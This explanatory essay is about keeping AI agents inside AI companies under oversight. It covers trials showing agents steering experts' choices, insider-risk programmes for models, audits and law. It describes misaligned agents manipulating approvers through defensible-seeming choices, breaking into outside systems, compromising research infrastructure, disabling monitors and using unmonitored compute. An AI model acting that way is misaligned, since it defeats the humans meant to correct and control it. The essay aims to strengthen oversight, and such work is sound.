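Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts still make the important decisions when they hand work to an agent. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, using a randomised trial with 50 professional analysts. Each analyst worked with the coding agent Claude Code to estimate how well an advisory programme had served farms in a fictional cooperative, and then recommended expanding or ending it.

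The analysts had to make four choices that experts could reasonably make either way, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or relative to money spent (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). For each choice, a secret coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent was told to stay honest, not falsify data, and change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way, according to KIberblick's German report on the trial, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

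The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. On average, about 86% chose an option when the coin flip made the agent favour it and about 14% when it made the agent favour the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points. The four coin flips were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

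Most analysts didn't seem to realise how much the agent had influenced them. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Asking approvers whether a decision was their own is therefore a poor safeguard.

Neither research experience, education nor trust in AI reliably changed the effect, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report on the study. Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent argued against them than if it agreed.

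Both options in the trial were defensible, so an analyst lost little by following the agent, and an expert with no strong preference might sensibly do so. The agent was also honest. The trial therefore doesn't show that people would approve something harmful 86% of the time. It was also small, and KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, but a 72-point effect is too large for the late registration to explain.

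Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports a second experiment, in which 233 people rated options for everyday problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling criticism at work, before and after talking to an AI adviser. Advisers that secretly promoted an inferior option moved preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. At least three quarters of the participants still called these advisers helpful. People choosing a fitness tracker have less knowledge and less at stake than a chief scientist approving a training run, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the experiment suggests that AI advisers can influence people even when the options aren't equally good.

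Together, the trials weaken the case for relying on human approval to stop a misaligned agent from taking control of the company. The agent could steer the company by proposing a long series of defensible choices about which experiment to run, which measure of safety to use or which result to present first, and it might not need approval for anything outrageous. A reviewer looking for errors would find none, and the people who approved each step would remember it as their own idea.

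If an organisation banned agents' advice on these decisions, the decisions might be more independent but considerably worse. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI.

The researchers suggest that agents should present the strongest case for both sides or ask for the user's view first. Asking first may not be enough, since analysts who had already chosen a side often switched when the agent disagreed. It would help more if the approver also wrote down their view and reasons before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that someone else could see when and why they changed their mind. For the most important decisions, a second approver could work from the raw results, or from a summary written by a different developer's model.

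Choosing approvers with the right expertise may help when a proposal contains an actual mistake. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) describes a study in which 20 professionals used an AI agent for the same data-science test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid answers. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, so they finished less. This is compatible with the larger trial, because expertise can reveal an error but can't settle a choice that has no right answer. The study also implies that an expert who approves many proposals very quickly is probably not using much of that expertise.

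### Treating models as insiders

Governments have long experience of limiting the damage that trusted people can do. In the United States, officials use common guidelines to decide who may see classified information, keep vetting those people afterwards and monitor activity on classified networks. In June 2026 Pistillo and colleagues proposed extending these insider-risk programmes to AI models. Most existing rules define an insider as a person, so they may not cover a model with the same access. This is a practical problem because models already run on classified American military networks.

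Under the proposal, an agency would test each model in the setting where it will work by trying to provoke it into misusing its access. The agency would then monitor the model continuously once it is in use, and keep strengthening its own controls in case testing and monitoring both fail. The agency would also decide in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model, and how it would then contain the model, withdraw its access and formally review the case.

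The proposal addresses government agencies, but an AI company could run the same programme on its own agents. The greatest benefit would probably come from deciding in advance what the consequences of an incident will be. After an incident, the people who depend on a model have strong reasons to decide that the problem was minor, and a written rule gives the security team grounds to disagree.

Investigators vetting a person can look into their debts, contacts and past conduct, but a new model has hardly any past to examine. However, what one copy of a model does is evidence about every other copy. If an agent breaks into an outside company, the developer learns something about all the agents running on the same model, whereas an engineer's dishonesty isn't evidence about their colleagues.

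This also makes suspending a company's main model far more disruptive than suspending an engineer, because it could stop tens of thousands of agents. A company would hesitate to do that over one alarming transcript. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August, other models quickly took over most of the freed chips in the work it analysed, which is somewhat reassuring. The replacements may have achieved less with those chips, but the work continued. A company that keeps an older, better-understood model ready can suspend a new one sooner.

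A rule that removed any model after a break-in would be hard to sustain. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026, so each company would have lost one of its own models. Graded penalties seem more realistic. A model that overreached might lose its access to training code and the internet but continue to do work that people or programs can easily check. However, a company might keep lowering the standard as each new model failed to meet it.

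### The price of slower work

All these safeguards need attention from people who are already busy. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August agents' interactive working hours outnumbered employees' by six to one. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees have responded by building tools to summarise and monitor agents' work, which saves time but adds another automated layer between people and what the agents do.

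Keeping people involved lengthens a project by a larger proportion as the rest of the work speeds up. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, five of them for human decisions. If agents do everything else ten times as fast, the project takes 14.5 days, about 1.5 times the 9.5 days it would take without the human decisions. If agents do everything else 100 times as fast, it takes about six days, more than six times the roughly one day it would take without them.

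This is why Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to lead companies to remove people from the process. They quote Anthropic's prediction that once models help build their successors, an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". A company that believes this will find it hard to spend five days on something a rival does in seconds.

Competitive pressure is stronger on some safeguards than on others. Compute accounting, separate identities and checks on internet access run alongside the work and barely delay it, so a company has no good competitive reason to leave them out. Reserving a short list of decisions for people also delays the work much less than involving them throughout. If people spent half a day on the two or three most dangerous decisions and left the rest to agents, the fastest version of the project would take about one and a half days instead of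 six.

Weak safeguards can also slow a company down. When OpenAI found in July that agents had compromised its research systems, it shut down the service in which its models trained until it could add restrictions. A company that counts the hours its staff spend on reviews, but not the days it loses to incidents, will overestimate how much safeguards slow it down. But this argument works best for frequent, visible failures, and gives a company little reason to guard against a takeover attempt that has never happened.

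The check that would do most to break a misalignment cycle is for people to examine each new model before it can touch the code that trains the next. It is also the check that competition is most likely to erode, because research has to wait for it and it takes longer as models become harder to test. While people still set the pace of research, a company could keep doing this check alone and fall only a little behind its rivals. Once agents set the pace, the company would probably need to know that its rivals were also waiting to examine their models.

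## Audits, outside assessors and legal duties

A company can't pause its work simply because its rivals promise to do the same. Each rival would gain by claiming to pause while continuing to work, so someone independent of all the companies has to check.

The same conflict of interest exists inside a single company. The people who run a project often decide how many reviewers it gets and how soon a new model may work on training code, and caution slows their own work. This can affect their judgement even if they are honest. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research, and found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its wording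 and the difficulty people have in judging such things. The conclusion may still have been right, but the company published it with a weak argument despite its own checks.

### Five kinds of check

Checks on a company differ in how much the checker can see, how independent the checker is of the company, and whether the checker can demand to see what the company would rather not show.

| Kind of check | Access | Independence | Power to compel |
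|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Potentially everything | Low, since auditor and project share an employer | Whatever the board grants |
| Invited outside assessment | What the company hands over | Moderate | None |
| Embedded assessors | Close to an employee's | Moderate, but they need the company's continued welcome | None, unless a law provides it |
| Government inspection | Whatever the law allows | High towards the company, lower towards politicians | Legal orders and penalties |
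| Protected whistleblowing | What one employee happens to know | Varies with the person | None, but it can alert somebody who has it |

Internal auditors know the systems best. They are most useful when they report to the board instead of to the executive whose project they audit.

An invited assessment can be very limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither. Reviewers in this position can find bad arguments but are unlikely to find facts that the company left out.

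Embedded assessors can ask an engineer why a log has a gap in it. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, points out that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

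Government inspectors have much stronger powers in other dangerous industries than in AI. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives the example of American nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time. Drug companies must submit their trial plans and results to the regulator before and during testing. Most of AI companies' duties begin when they release a product.

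### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, is the best test so far of voluntary access. METR asked whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any change was due to AI. The assessment required some of the same records that an audit of unmonitored compute would need.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work inside Anthropic began on August 12, ended on October 29 and took up the time of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR got more access than it expected, but that Anthropic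 could decline individual requests. METR did not test the unreleased models and had not asked to.

The records showed, among other things, when most of Anthropic's staff could first use each model. People who follow only public releases can't tell when the company starts using a model internally, and some models are never released.

METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The estimate rests partly on a composite score from many benchmarks, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before. Under other reasonable assumptions, that figure could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR also relied on other evidence, and readers can't see much of it.

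Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR lists the subjects on which it saw important evidence it could not describe. These subjects include estimates of how quickly the company's methods are improving, and details of its bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

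By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, its earlier assessment of four companies, noted few redactions that mattered to its conclusions. Companies may be more willing to disclose how their agents misbehave than how fast their research is progressing. If so, compute records will be among the hardest things for outsiders to get permission to discuss.

The public still learned something from the assessment that it could not have learned from Anthropic. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less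 than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

Voluntary access worked much less well for compute. Midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic had estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research compute between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That figure covers a single week, and for now Anthropic is the only source for it. In its September proposal for measuring AI development, Anthropic said outside evaluators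 should monitor compute allocation.

Completing the check would not have shown whether agents used their chips as the job descriptions claimed. But it would have required someone outside Anthropic to sort the company's compute by purpose, which an audit for unmonitored compute would also require. METR could disclose that Anthropic had dropped the check, but it could not insist on finishing it.

Outside assessors may also be unable to confirm that a company has fixed what they find. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI examining the system that monitors its internal agents, and found vulnerabilities in the version that existed up to July 21. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but according to Bot Mutiny, METR has not verified this.

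### What an audit of this risk would have to see

An auditor would have to find out whether a misaligned agent could run unobserved, and whether it could use that freedom to steer the company. This requires evidence about compute, permissions, monitoring and decisions. Wherever possible, the auditor should not rely on the people or agents under audit to select that evidence.

To audit compute use, an auditor needs the total chip-hours as well as the company's account of how it used them. If the company rents its chips, the auditor should get the total directly from the cloud provider, just as a financial auditor asks the bank for a client's balance. The auditor could then pick jobs at random and examine what actually ran.

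Sampling is less useful for permissions. Suppose an auditor checks 300 of Anthropic's roughly 30,000 agents and finds that none can switch off its own monitor. By the rule of three, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the agents can do so. But almost 300 agents could still have that ability, as many as in the earlier example of a rogue deployment. A program that reads the complete permission records would work much better, as long as the auditor controls the program and has tested whether the records match what agents can do.

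The auditor would measure how much the monitors cover by counting sessions on the servers that run the models and comparing that number with the number of sessions the monitors read. A company's own coverage figure may leave out platforms where it never installed a monitor. The auditor should also plant faults without telling the reviewers and time how long the company takes to stop an agent.

To check whether people are making the decisions reserved for them, an auditor might trace 20 of the year's largest training runs and releases back to their approvals, and establish who approved each one, what they had read and who or what had written it. If people approved most of them within three minutes, based on summaries written by AI agents, they would have made those decisions only formally.

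Agents do too much work for auditors to read much of it. Two and a half people working for 11 weeks work about 1,100 hours in total. If a fifth of Anthropic's 30,000 agents are active at any time, they work about 11 million hours in the same period, or about 10,000 hours for each hour the assessors work. An audit therefore has to test the safeguards and check the results against a small sample of the agents' work.

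An assessment also has to keep up with changes to the system. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes and connects to new tools every day in February. By March the assessment may describe a version that no longer exists. Assessors based on site can notice changes as they happen, and unannounced checks give a company less opportunity to prepare.

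### What the law requires inside a company

Laws on advanced AI cover internal use, but unevenly. Kwon and Casper examined the laws as they stood in January 2026 and found three gaps. The laws often leave unclear when internal use triggers a duty, assessments happen at fixed points while internal systems keep changing, and regulators may not know that a system exists. The table compares the main laws they studied.

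| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it reach internal use? | Yes | Yes, with a link to New York | Probably, when a company puts a system into service for its own use |
| Regular duty | Confidential risk summary every quarter | Confidential risk summary every quarter | New assessment when the company finds that a model has changed materially |
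| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Reports throughout the model's life |
| What regulators see of a purely internal model | Summaries and incident reports | Summaries and incident reports | Mainly a high-level description of safety processes, and incident reports |

SB 53 is in force, and the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both require large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also review their assessments before releasing a model or using it "extensively" inside the company.

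Neither law defines "extensively". A company could argue that 100 agents working on a new model, or even 1,000, are still an experiment. The quarterly summaries partly avoid this problem, but they don't include the underlying test results, and neither law gives regulators an independent way to verify them. The summaries can also go out of date quickly, since agent activity at a company like OpenAI can nearly double within a quarter.

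New York's law requires large developers to register with the state and renew their registration every two years. The register shows officials which companies to question, but not which models those companies are running internally.

The EU has a broader legal basis. Kwon and Casper read the AI Act's phrase "for own use" as covering internal deployment. The Act exempts systems that serve only scientific research, but they think a model that speeds up commercial AI development should not qualify. These boundaries remain untested. The code of practice calls for companies to reassess a model when it gains new tools or more compute, which suits internal agents. But the company judges whether the change is large enough, so a long series of small changes might never trigger a new assessment. Companies must submit their most detailed reports only when they place a model on the market.

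Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But the audits don't start until 2028, and by then AI agents may already have taken over the work that the auditors are supposed to examine. Annual audits are also too infrequent to keep up with systems that change every week.

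California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney proposed it in 2025, would have let the state approve private verifiers to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection in court if their systems caused harm. This would have given companies a reason to seek outside checks voluntarily, but also to choose the most lenient verifier, so much would have depended on how readily the state withdrew its approval.

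Later law has therefore begun to close the verification gap, in one state and from 2028. It has done less about the other two.

### Employees who speak up

A whistleblower can reveal problems that an outsider would not know to ask about, such as staff routinely switching off a monitor. SB 53 requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report concerns and to send monthly updates on the investigation. It protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

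This wording suits a safety researcher, but an infrastructure engineer who finds 60 supposedly idle chips running at full power may not have that responsibility, even though they could be the only person who has seen them. Kwon and Casper say the RAISE Act has no equivalent protection.

Whistleblowing will probably also become less effective as agents do more of a company's work, because fewer people will see misconduct they could report. An agent could report misconduct too, but copies of a misaligned model would have little reason to report one another.

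### Federal proposals in December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three major proposals before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Rep. Lori Trahan's revised version of the FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Approval at release does little to prevent an AI takeover from inside the developer, because the developer may already have used the model in its own research for months.

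The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to addressing the problem. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, so even if Congress passed it this month, they would not apply until the middle of 2028.

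An earlier federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights. But its main sanction is a ban on deployment, which it defines as giving access to somebody outside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could fail to cooperate and still run a powerful internal system for years, unless an employee spoke up or the company eventually released the model.

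Emergency powers have the same weakness, because an official can't order a company to stop a model the official has never heard of. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want a minimum reporting standard in place before governments need to use emergency orders or containment plans, so that governments know how much of its research each company has handed to agents. They propose that the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) set up a task force to draft the standard quickly. Companies would then all report the same measures, with some of the reporting going only to the government.

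AI companies also try to shape these laws. A draft federal bill by Anthropic leaked in October 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. A weak federal law that replaced Illinois's audits could leave internal systems with less outside scrutiny than no federal law would.

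### Objections to outside checks

Companies reasonably worry that assessors will expose their secrets. A rival or a foreign government could learn a lot from training methods, and each additional person with access could leak them. But an audit of this risk requires little information about those methods. An auditor could publish that a company had accounted for 99.2% of its chip-hours, or had taken a median of 40 minutes to stop a planted fault, without revealing how it trains its models. Confidential reports to a regulator can include more detail. Where a company insists on redactions, assessors can list the subjects they can't discuss, as METR does, so that readers can at least judge how much is missing.

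The objection that outside assessors depend on companies' goodwill is harder to answer. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies, but that they give it access and tokens. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access. One member of its team at Anthropic had also received a job offer from the company. That person declined the offer, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed their work.

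METR's record is somewhat reassuring. It criticised Anthropic's risk report in May, still gained deeper access by the autumn, and then disclosed the dropped compute check. But outsiders hear only from the assessors that companies choose to invite. If a company quietly passes over the harshest candidates, the published assessments can all be honest and still give too favourable a picture overall. A law could reduce this problem by having a regulator choose the assessors and pay them from a fee on all large developers.

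Audits can also become a formality, because companies write many of the rules they have to follow. Nathan Calvin, a critic whose complaints Mowshowitz discusses, says that Anthropic's framework for complying with regulation contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei defended this as necessary for flexibility. An auditor who only confirmed that the company had followed such a framework would learn nothing about unmonitored compute.

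Auditors can avoid much of this by measuring results, such as how many planted faults a company catches. Penalties matter too. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Anthropic has recently been spending about that much on compute and infrastructure every 13 minutes. An order to pause internal use of a model until the company fixed the problem would cost far more, giving companies a much stronger reason to avoid it.

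But that order would give great power to officials, who have interests of their own. The government buys AI systems as well as regulating them, and Amodei lists a clash with the Department of War among the stands that have cost Anthropic money. An administration could use a safety inspection to punish a company that refused it something, or to gain privileged access to the most capable models. A law that puts inspectors inside an AI company also increases the number of people who could misuse the company's systems from within.

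Separating the power to inspect a company from the power to order a pause would reduce the danger. Inspectors could have the right to see the company's systems but not to run them or give orders. Another official could order a pause but would have to justify it to a court. The pause should take effect immediately, because a misaligned agent could keep using the company's chips while the court decided, and it should lapse after a few days unless a judge extends it.
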